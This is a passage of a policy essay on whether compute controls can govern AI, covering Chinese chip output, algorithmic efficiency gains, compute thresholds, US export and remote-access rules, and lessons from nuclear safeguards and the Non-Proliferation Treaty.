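These ratios show who is ahead in a race, but a treaty inspector would care more about absolute quantities. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is at most 18 percent of what Nvidia might make in 2028, but 60 to 90 percent of all the AI compute in the world at the end of 2025. Huawei's 2026 output alone would, on paper, fill almost nine clusters of 100,000 H100s. China could therefore remain far behind the United States through 2030 and still make enough chips to train models that worry other governments.

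So far China has not built data centres on the American scale. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world.

### How much compute a given capability needs

Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The range is probably this wide partly because the data are noisy and partly because researchers measure different things. One researcher might measure how much less compute a new model needs to predict text as well as an old one did. Another might measure how much less a later developer needs to match last year's best model on tests of skill. The second figure is likely to be larger, because it includes improvements made after the main training run and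 gains from training on the stronger model's answers. It also overstates the later developer's progress if the first developer used more compute than necessary.

The choice of estimate matters a great deal for governance. If the yearly factor is *g*, the time for the compute needed to fall by a factor *F* is

$$t = \frac{\ln F}{\ln g}$$

The last row of this table gives an estimate of when a model that needs 100,000 chips today could be trained in the same time on one of those chips.

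| Fall in compute needed | At 3-fold a year | At 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.1 years | 7 months |
| 100-fold | 4.2 years | 1.1 years |
| 100,000-fold | 10.5 years | 2.8 years |

Neither rate can be expected to hold for a decade, and the bottom row extrapolates well beyond the evidence. But the range is wide enough that a legal threshold could stay useful for several years or be out of date before regulators finish writing the guidance. Barnett thinks governance through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

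### Published weights and scattered training

By the same formula, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and the same algorithms as everyone else would reach the leader's current level in roughly 7 months to 2.1 years. If it then published the weights, anyone with a few suitable chips could run the model. Epoch AI notes that Chinese developers tend to publish theirs. Export controls on chips may therefore delay the release of a capability by months or a couple of years without preventing it.

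This calculation roughly estimates the lag caused by a shortage of compute. The measured lag could be shorter if the follower trains on the leader's outputs, or longer if the leader keeps its best methods secret. A developer could also have a model and decide not to release it.

Training a model across separate sites would weaken control through compute in a different way. The developer would still need a lot of compute in total, but no single cluster would be large enough to attract attention. The obstacle is slow communication between sites. In one of Nvidia's Blackwell racks, each chip can send 900 gigabytes a second to the other chips, but only 100 gigabytes a second out of the rack. Links between cities are usually much slower. Developers can get around this by letting each site train its own copy of the model for a while and then merging compressed versions of the changes, though this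 sacrifices some efficiency or quality.

Barnett expects that governments would have to cap the memory of unmonitored clusters or lower the size at which monitoring starts if these methods became good enough to train dangerous models. They could also ask internet providers to look for the traffic from such training, but a competent adversary might hide it. Scattered training is more dangerous when many chips are untracked, so smuggling and better training methods would each increase the danger from the other.

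### Which chokepoints are holding

The chokepoints closest to the factory are holding best.

| Stage | State | How long it might last |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | Holding | Until after 2030, on Epoch AI's estimate |
| Advanced packaging | Holding, with little evidence on Chinese capacity | No estimate; Huawei's plans for 2028 are the first real test |
| High-bandwidth memory | Holding in 2026, loosening quickly | Much weaker by 2028–2030 |
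| Ownership of chips | Tightening among legal buyers, leaking through smuggling and rental | No estimate |
| Compute needed for a given capability | Slipping | A 100-fold fall in roughly 1 to 4 years |
| Access to weights | Slipping, and impossible to reverse after release | Roughly 7 months to 2 years behind the leader, for a developer with a tenth of the compute |

Governments could still control the supply of advanced chips in 2030 but no longer control who can build a model as capable as those of 2026, which matters for choosing what governance to build. If Chinese EUV machines do not arrive until after 2030, the American side of the supply chain will have leverage over the best chips for at least another four years. In that time, algorithmic progress would cut the compute needed for today's best models about 80-fold, even at the slowest estimated rate. A training run that takes 100,000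 chips now would then take about 1,200, and many ordinary companies could buy or rent more than that.

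## Which governance measures need scarce compute and which do not

If AI capabilities come to require little compute while advanced chips stay scarce, some governance measures will stop working, but those that never depended on chips will work much as before.

### How a capability spreads

Training a model gets cheaper for two separate reasons. Chips do more operations per dollar, and algorithms need fewer operations for the same result. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, put both into one expression. Here *i* is the money a developer spends, *f<sub>h</sub>* turns money into operations, *f<sub>a</sub>* turns operations into performance, and *p* is the performance that results:

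$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Both functions improve over time. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

The improvement has two effects, which *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) had already defined for data. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance each year, so the developers with the biggest budgets reach each new level first.

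Suppose that three developers can use 10<sup>27</sup>, 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>23</sup> operations for training, and that some capability needs 10<sup>26</sup> today. Only the largest can train a model with that capability now. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and the developers' compute stays the same, the middle developer can do so after 2.1 years and the smallest after 6.3. By then the largest developer's 10<sup>27</sup> operations do what 10<sup>30</sup> would do today, and it still has 10,000 times the smallest developer's compute.

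Real gaps can be wider or narrower than this. Leading developers have widened the gap by raising their spending faster than everyone else and now publishing little about their methods. The gap narrows when performance nears a ceiling. For example, software could read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy by the early 2000s, so larger budgets brought almost no improvement and smaller developers caught up. The simple model also leaves out cases where developers publish their weights or have them stolen, which spreads the capability at once.

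AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. A government has a frontier target if it cares about whatever the most advanced models can do at the time, and a fixed-capability target if it cares about one ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox. Control over compute can serve a frontier target for as long as the best models need the biggest clusters, but it serves a fixed-capability target only until the price of developing that ability has fallen.

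### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

A capability that needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today will need 10<sup>26</sup>/*g*<sup>3</sup> after three years if algorithms improve *g*-fold a year. The table uses three values of *g* from the lower part of the range that Barnett cites, 3 to 60. It assumes each H100 does 3×10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, about 30 percent of its rated speed.

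| Yearly gain | Compute needed after three years | Time on 10,000 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 386 days | 43,000 |
| 3-fold | 3.7×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 14 days | 1,600 |
| 6-fold | 4.6×10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 43 hours | 200 |
| 16-fold | 2.4×10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 2.3 hours | 10 |

At any of the three rates, the training run falls below both the European and American thresholds within three years. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold to follow the capability, but at threefold annual gains it would have to drop 27-fold in three years. It would then cover any company that trained on 1,600 H100s for three months, including many whose models lacked the capability.

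Compute thresholds have never covered narrow models well. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP to train, a millionth of California's threshold. Pilz and colleagues note that similar tools could play a crucial role in developing biological weapons.

A compute threshold is better at identifying frontier developers, whose largest runs will probably stay above it. The European Commission can change its threshold and designate models that fall below it. California applies its heavier duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a test that better algorithms do not weaken. It also requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year.

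### American controls on chips

Export controls depend on the chokepoint more directly than any other measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs them, issued its first broad rules on AI chips in October 2022. BIS said they were meant to restrict China's ability to buy and make advanced chips. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the rules. From November 2023, exporters also needed a licence to supply these chips to any company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, even for use at an office in Singapore.

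The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went much further. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a worldwide licence requirement, with 18 countries in a top tier and limits on what many others could receive. The rule also put the weights of advanced models under export control and offered data-centre operators a standing authorisation if they accepted conditions on security and access. It would have used access to scarce chips to set security standards in much of the world. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Because the change of government ended the rule so early, we don't know how well such a system would survive the spread of chips.

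Policy on Nvidia's H200 also reversed. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to China. The rule that followed, from BIS (2026), caps a chip's sales to China at half the volume sold for use in the United States and requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment. The buyer must also screen its users, and Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that this covers anyone who rents the chips remotely. The government was trading chips for safeguards on their use, which is close to the strategy of building governance while the leverage lasts. But those sales have since stopped, so the conditions have no effect.

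Renting chips was the largest gap in the export rules. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers.

BIS moved to close the gap on 19 November 2026 with a rule described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company from a restricted country more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that this is about 750 H100s. Most chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer is an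 American company and the supplier files monthly reports.

The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a foreign data centre starts renting its existing chips to a Chinese company above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs permission. As the number of installed chips grows, this rule therefore weakens less than a control on shipments does.

The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was outside its regulations, and that Congress has not passed the bill that would extend its powers. Another weakness is that the rule covers only chips under American jurisdiction. BIS has warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips may break American rules, but it has little means of enforcing that inside China.

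The limit is also a fixed quantity of compute. WilmerHale calls it notably low, at less than half of what the Diffusion Rule let companies export without a licence as a small order. 750 H100s do about 2.3×10<sup>17</sup> useful operations a second, so a company that rented just under the limit would need 14 years for a 10<sup>26</sup>-FLOP training run today. But if training efficiency tripled every year, the company would need 190 days to train an equally capable model three years from now, or 24 days if efficiency rose sixfold every year.

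### Customer checks and licences for developers

Cloud providers can ask who a customer is and who owns it, look for jobs large enough to train an advanced model, and cut off anyone who causes harm. Pilz and colleagues propose wider use of such checks and cite as a precedent Amazon's refusal to host the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The remote-access rule gives the checks some legal force, but only for Chinese ownership. It requires exporters to keep records of how a foreign data centre screens its customers and to treat a failure to provide enough information as a warning sign.

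These checks depend on a few companies owning most rented compute, which could remain true even if several chipmakers compete. They also depend on the size of the job. A developer that needs 10,000 chips has few providers to choose from, but one that needs 200 could rent from a small provider that doesn't vet its customers, or buy 25 servers. Providers could still spot mass deployment, which takes a lot of compute.

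Licensing would go further by requiring developers to get permission before they train or release certain models. It needs few enough developers for an agency to supervise, all within reach of the law, and a test for who must apply, usually a compute threshold. Pilz and colleagues expect that overseeing the largest developers would address the most severe risks, at least for a time. That approach suits a policy aimed at the most advanced models, but to restrict a fixed capability, the agency would have to license smaller and smaller developers every year.

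In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan object that it would also have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to hosted ones, which would give a government standing authority over what researchers may publish. They ask people who favour such controls to say in advance where they would stop.

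### Measures that do not need scarce chips

DNA screening and its upkeep have little to do with who makes chips. A company that makes DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. This works the same way whether the customer got the idea from a frontier model, a downloaded one or a textbook. Screening relies on a different chokepoint, the suppliers of DNA, and it fails if a customer can find one that does not screen or can buy a machine to make the DNA. Better AI could also weaken it if a design tool produced a harmful sequence unlike any on the list, so screening needs upkeep.

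**Cyber defence.** Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders benefited more than attackers, partly because they had deeper access to the systems being tested. They admit that, for a period in the early internet, teenagers could take major websites offline. They want governments to pay for AI-assisted testing of schools, hospitals and power grids, which have few defences now.

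This kind of defence may need a lot of compute. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, warns that defenders may not be able to afford the best AI for every system they have to protect, while an attacker can pick one target. Cyber defence is therefore easier when compute is cheap and plentiful, and export controls that raised the price of compute in friendly countries would make it harder.

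**Liability.** A court can make a company pay for harm regardless of which chips it used, though the threat of a lawsuit won't deter a terrorist. The victim has to find a defendant who can pay and prove the defendant's connection to the harm, and both get harder once people run downloaded models on their own machines. Cloud providers' records could help trace harm to its source, as Pilz and colleagues suggest, so concentrated compute helps with liability but isn't required for it.

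**Evaluation methods.** A test of whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen stays useful as models spread. But testers need access to the newest models, which only a few developers have, and governments may have to require those developers to provide it. The performance effect makes this early access valuable, because an ability that appears in a frontier model this year will probably be within reach of much smaller developers a few years later.

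### Delaying the spread or preparing for it

Toner calls the period before a capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer", during which governments know what is coming and can prepare. She was responding to safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and AI executive Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous models away from malicious actors indefinitely. They would track advanced chips, secure model weights and build safeguards into the models. Toner accepts most of their premises, including that some groups would attempt an attack and that a single successful one could kill millions.

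She rejects their solution because it would become more intrusive and less effective each year. She compares it to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land. The last column of the threshold table shows the same trend. To keep the example capability from anyone willing to spend three months on it, inspectors would have to watch clusters as small as 43,000 H100s today. In three years, that threshold would fall to 1,600 H100s at the slowest rate and ten at the fastest.

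Kapoor and Narayanan add that non-proliferation depends on a single chokepoint, so a society that had relied on it would have no other defence if one breakthrough made training much cheaper. They also estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. Toner's longer estimate, often a couple of years, is for how long it takes before something that needed a world-class cluster can run on a good laptop.

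Hendrycks and his co-authors could best reply that preparation may not work where attackers have the advantage. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model, where even a very capable model might struggle to find a cure. Preparation also requires many institutions to act together, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government has a poor record of organising this. They also concede that an attacker does not have to wait for any organisation to change how it works. On this view, a year's delay is worth having even if the barrier later fails.

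The resilience camp can accept much of this. Toner supports limited delay and thinks export controls can realistically limit who can build world-class clusters. Kapoor and Narayanan regard chip controls as a modest intervention and see some value in testing models before release. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) presents adaptation as a complement to controls on AI development and spread, and argues that these controls become less feasible as the number of developers grows. So the dispute is mostly about how long a delay can last and how much freedom is worth giving up for it.

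Chip controls can add to the delay only in some circumstances. The buffer ends when the first of three things happens:

$$\text{buffer} = \min(t_{\text{train}},\ t_{\text{publish}},\ t_{\text{steal}})$$

The three times are how long it takes until an attacker can train the model, until somebody publishes one as good, and until somebody steals one. If the attacker has 64 H100s and 90 days, and algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train today would be out of the attacker's reach for nearly six years. If another developer publishes a comparable model after eight months, the buffer is eight months. Stopping small groups from buying chips would not lengthen it. Slowing the developers who publish might, and so might persuading them to hold back particular models.

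For misuse, the case for preparation seems stronger than the case for delay, though delay can buy time to prepare. Biological weapons are the hardest case because vaccines take so long, but screening and controls on materials can stop a biological attack at a physical step. Toner is much less confident that adaptation would protect anyone from AI systems that escape human control. That danger would probably appear first in the largest models, where compute controls work best.

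The table sets out what each measure depends on and what it could still do once capability, chips and know-how have spread.

| Measure | What it depends on | What remains after diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | A few chipmakers under American or allied law | Rivals build large clusters more slowly while their own chips lag; no hold over small clusters |
| Remote-access rule | American jurisdiction over the chips, and a fixed limit of about 750 H100s | Leverage over American-technology chips already abroad; little effect on efficient training below the limit |
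| Compute thresholds in law | A stable link between compute and capability | Duties on frontier developers; cheaper copies and narrow models escape |
| Cloud customer checks | A few large providers, and jobs too big for anyone else | Detection of the largest training runs and of mass deployment |
| Developer licensing | A small number of developers within reach of the law | Supervision of the leading firms |
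| DNA synthesis screening | Suppliers of DNA that all screen their orders | Nearly all of it, if the lists keep up |
| Cyber defence | Skilled staff, money and plentiful compute | Nearly all of it, if defenders can afford good models |
| Liability | A defendant whom the victim can identify and who can pay | Claims against companies; little against anonymous users |
| Evaluation methods | Trained testers with access to models | The methods; early access to frontier models only where a law or contract secures it |

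## Historical evidence from nuclear non-proliferation

In 1945 the United States had a stronger hold over nuclear technology than it has over AI chips today. It was the only country with atomic bombs, and with its allies it controlled almost all the uranium then being mined. Until the early 1950s American governments mostly tried to deny the technology to other countries, and after that they shared it on conditions. The Soviet Union broke the American monopoly on the bomb in four years, but many of the conditions are still in force, even though some thirty countries now run nuclear power stations and several compete to sell the fuel.

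### Denial, 1944 to 1949

General Leslie Groves, who directed the wartime Manhattan Project, wanted to control the bomb's raw material as well as its design. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), his staff searched tens of thousands of documents for ore deposits in more than fifty countries. The project moved the money for this search through Groves's personal bank account to hide it from Congress. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy mineral rights, and in 1945 the trust secured exclusive rights to the output of the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo.

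Groves reported the results to Secretary of War Robert Patterson in a secret letter, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves)* (1945). His figure for how much uranium the trust's countries controlled depended on what he counted.

| Uranium counted | Trust countries | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Output of countries already producing it | 97% | 3% |
| Large lower-grade deposits that could open soon | 60% (South Africa) | 40% (Sweden) |
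| Large low-grade deposits that could open in ten years or more, at any cost | 35% (United States and India) | 65% (Russia and Argentina) |

Groves played down the bottom row because he thought Russian ore was "far inferior" and probably unavailable "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". Stalin did disregard the costs. The Soviet Union took ore from East Germany and Czechoslovakia, opened its own mines, and had enough for industrial-scale enrichment by 1948. Groves himself assumed that 100 tons was a practicable minimum stock for an atomic project, so the Soviet Union did not need a large share of the world's supply.

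Concentration figures for AI chips, such as TSMC's 90 percent share of advanced packaging, resemble the top row of this table. They measure who produces today and are a poor guide to what a determined state could produce if it ignored the cost. Epoch AI's forecasts of Huawei's output in 2030 are closer to the bottom row, which was the row that mattered for nuclear proliferation.

Secrecy was no more effective. The McMahon Act of August 1946 created a legal category of "restricted data" that covered both civilian and military information, and people who passed it on could face the death penalty. Soviet spies had already obtained the bomb's design. The act mainly shut out Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* describes British contingency plans for producing plutonium, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952.

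American officials also misjudged how long their lead would last. Houghton, a historian of atomic intelligence, found a consensus among spies, scientists, soldiers and politicians that the first Soviet bomb would come in 1953 at the earliest. It came in August 1949. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had overseen the wartime research, were closer, expecting the lead to last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Groves still insisted in 1948 that Soviet industry lacked the precision and skill to come close to matching the Manhattan Project. Forecasts that Chinese chipmaking will stay behind until a given year deserve caution for the same reason, although today's forecasters can see much more of Chinese industry than Groves could see of Soviet industry.

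### The Baruch Plan

The United States also offered, conditionally, to give up its atomic monopoly. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, advised by a board that David Lilienthal chaired, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. The authority would own or run every activity that could lead to a bomb, starting with the raw materials. The board did not think inspectors could police national programmes, according to a history of the report by the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American weapons plant. It also wanted the authority to do research and run plants because a body that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise new threats, according to the Los Alamos National Laboratory. *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on the nuclear secrecy blog Restricted Data, stresses that the plan relied on physical control of materials rather than secrecy.

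President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* says his one major change was to enforcement, with violators facing "immediate and certain" punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban nuclear weapons and discuss controls afterwards. The United States would not surrender its bombs before the controls were working, and the Soviet Union would not accept controls while only the United States had bombs. At the end of the year the UN's Atomic Energy Commission backed the plan by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked it.

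Researchers disagree about whether fairer terms could have worked. Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises a study in which Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to lock in American dominance. Soviet archives suggest that the terms mattered less. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, Stalin had started a crash programme to build the bomb. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Gromyko was certain forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, because Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his.

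If Gromyko was right, the episode shows a limit to what any chokepoint can do. Control over uranium gave the United States power over countries that wanted to buy its nuclear technology, but almost none over a rival that was building its own. China is currently between the two, since it still wants American chips but is building a supply chain to replace them.

### Selling access on conditions

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace". Governments would contribute uranium and fissile material, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction, to an international agency, which would make it available for electricity, medicine and farming. The Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for limits on weapons, explains that he gave up strict secrecy largely because he expected the United States to lose its advantage soon, once the Soviet Union could offer other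 countries peaceful nuclear help itself.

Most countries that wanted a reactor from the United States also needed enriched uranium, which contains a higher share of the fissile isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium. For years, the United States was almost the only seller outside the Soviet bloc. In return for reactors and fuel, buyers promised to use them only for peaceful purposes, kept records and admitted American inspectors. The United States signed its first such agreements within two years of President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech.

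The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957. Eisenhower's pool of donated material never took shape as he had described it, but the agency took on inspections instead. Nuclear Engineering International dates this change to 1962, when the United States empowered the agency to carry out the inspections, or "safeguards", in existing and future US agreements with individual countries. Officials had regarded international safeguards as a stopgap until the great powers agreed on disarmament, but the safeguards became the foundation of the whole non-proliferation regime.

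Nuclear safeguards are the best historical case for using temporary leverage to build lasting governance. By about 1980, European plants were competing with American ones to sell enriched uranium, but the safeguards continued because the inspectors no longer worked for the United States. If only the American government had enforced the safeguards, they would have weakened each time a customer found another seller.

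Atoms for Peace also spread the technology it was meant to control. *Atoms for Peace Program*, an encyclopedia article, credits it with the safeguards system but concludes that it also made it easier for some states to pursue weapons. Glick-Unterman's *Atomizing Iran* traces the start of Iran's nuclear programme to it. It did not slow the arms race either, as the American arsenal grew from just over 1,000 weapons to around 22,000 while Eisenhower was in office. An AI programme that offered chips in exchange for inspection would run a similar risk, which would probably be harder to contain because the same chips can serve a hospital and train a dangerous model on the same day.

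### The 1968 treaty and how inspectors check it

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It lets the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons, but they must not help others to get them and must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return they get a right to peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Any member can leave on three months' notice.

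Safeguards begin with a declaration. A state tells the agency what nuclear material it has, where it is and how each plant works. Inspectors then check the books against the material. For a chosen period and part of a plant, they calculate the "material unaccounted for":

$$\text{MUF} = (B + X - Y) - E$$

*B* is the stock at the start, *X* is what came in, *Y* is what went out and *E* is the stock at the end. Between visits, cameras record what happens in storage areas, and seals show whether anyone has opened a container, though they cannot prevent theft. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends making AI chips tamper-evident too, rather than promising that nobody could ever break them.

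The agency aims to detect in good time if a "significant quantity" of nuclear material goes missing, which is roughly what a state would need for one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For material that a state could use in a bomb almost at once, the agency aims to detect the loss within about a month.

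Measurement errors make this difficult at large plants. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium from spent fuel each year, and the standard error of its annual balance is 1 percent, or 80 kg. To have a 95 percent chance of noticing a theft, with false alarms only 5 percent of the time, the missing amount would have to be about 3.29 standard errors:

$$3.29 \times 80\ \text{kg} \approx 263\ \text{kg} \approx 33\ \text{significant quantities}$$

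Material accounting alone would therefore miss the theft of enough plutonium for dozens of bombs, so at such plants the agency adds continuous monitoring and more frequent balances. Ordinary power stations are much easier to safeguard because their fuel comes in large numbered assemblies that inspectors can count. Inspectors could count AI chips in the same way, but counting alone would not detect the training of a banned model, because no chip has to leave the building. Fuel has to be removed from a power station and processed elsewhere before it can be used in a bomb.

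### Failures and repairs

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s. India had promised to use the reactor peacefully, but the terms of supply did not require inspections, and India called the test peaceful. The main supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its guidelines, which the IAEA published in 1978, list equipment that members will export only under safeguards. India's reactor remained without safeguards because its suppliers could not add a condition that they had left out of the sale. Suppliers of AI chips sold without a monitoring feature would have the same problem, although chips wear out sooner than reactors.

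The Nuclear Suppliers Group consists of governments that coordinate their own export rules, and the IAEA has no power over them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that controls on compute would likewise depend on states acting together outside any new AI agency. Suppliers can also agree to relax their rules, as they did in 2008 when the group exempted India from its main rule, more for diplomatic reasons than because of safeguards.

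Iraq was a treaty member in good standing when it began a secret effort to enrich uranium in the 1980s. Inspectors could check only the material that Iraq declared, and they learned how large the programme was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. In response, the Additional Protocol of 1997 requires states that adopt it to describe their wider nuclear industry, including factories that handle no nuclear material, and to let inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and take samples. Adoption is voluntary. About 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but Iran has not ratified it. Even with better rules, inspectors need help knowing where to look, and *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that the discoveries in Iraq and Iran depended partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

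The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network exposed a different gap, because its suppliers were private workshops and middlemen, several of them in countries outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Khan took centrifuge designs from a contractor to a European enrichment company in the 1970s, and his network later sold designs and equipment to Iran, North Korea and Libya. In 2003 American and European authorities stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, many of them made in Malaysia. The next year the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every country to outlaw such trade and control its exports.

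These repairs came one to six years after the failures. All of them built on existing institutions, which supports Wilkinson and colleagues' argument that a crisis mostly strengthens whatever is in place. Nobody has repaired the treaty's withdrawal clause, which North Korea invoked in 2003 before testing a bomb in 2006.

The Khan network is also a partial exception to the usual claim that nuclear technology can be controlled because it is physical. Centrifuge drawings were as easy to copy as an AI model's weights, and they leaked to several countries. But Khan's customers still had to build precise machines and feed them uranium for years, which gave inspectors, spies and diplomats time to act. Someone who copies a model's weights needs only a few chips to use them.

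### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty-five

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said that by the 1970s an American president might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed nations. Today there are nine: the five nuclear states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) cites an estimate of 12,241 warheads in January 2025, 90 percent of them American or Russian. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the treaty in 1991.

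Researchers disagree about how much of the difference the treaty explains. Kennedy's figure reflected how many countries would be able to build a bomb, and many of them may never have wanted one. States that did not want a bomb had little reason not to join, while India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out, so a simple comparison of members with non-members overstates the treaty's effect. American protection also made a bomb less necessary for West Germany, Japan and others. When South Korea and Taiwan explored weapons programmes in the 1970s, the United States used their dependence on it to make them stop.

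The treaty did, however, give countries some assurance that their neighbours were not building bombs. It also gave the United States a specific demand to make, as when it pressed South Korea to ratify the treaty, which South Korea did in 1975. In 2016 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to adjust statistically for the kinds of state that join, and still found that members were less likely to seek weapons. This is reasonable evidence that the treaty helped, but not that it explains most of the gap between nine and twenty-five. Military alliances explain some of the rest, and control over chips does not provide that kind of leverage.

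The treaty has lasted, but its members find it increasingly hard to agree on anything new. They review it about every five years, but last agreed on a final document in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). The review conference of April and May 2026 was the third in a row to end without one. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, withheld the draft because he saw no consensus on it. A major reason was a sentence, which the United States insisted on, saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites. Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

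Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, sees a narrower problem. All three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue, and he concludes that they should not focus on such issues, even if they cannot ignore them. His reading fits the fact that safeguards can continue without a conference document, but it fits less well with the broader disagreements over disarmament. New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, and negotiators dropped a call for a successor from the draft. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses in November. Even so, Việt Nam News' *11th NPT Review Conference under Việt Nam’s presidency concludes* (2026) reports that delegations reaffirmed the treaty as a cornerstone of international security,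 and that the treaty's 191 members plan to review it again in 2031.

The attacks on Iran may do more lasting damage than the missing document. A state accepts inspectors partly because they can show that its programme is peaceful. If inspected sites can be bombed anyway, states have less reason to accept inspections, and a government deciding whether to declare its AI data centres would take this into account.

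### What writers on AI take from this history

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many propose an AI equivalent of the IAEA, an idea that OpenAI's leaders supported in 2023, while others draw on other parts of nuclear history. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines an international AI agency with a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", countries would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely and keep essential inputs from states that stay outside. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Ramiah and colleagues, uses the NPT and the IAEA as models for a system that could halt AI training, with hardware caps on computation and chip registries.

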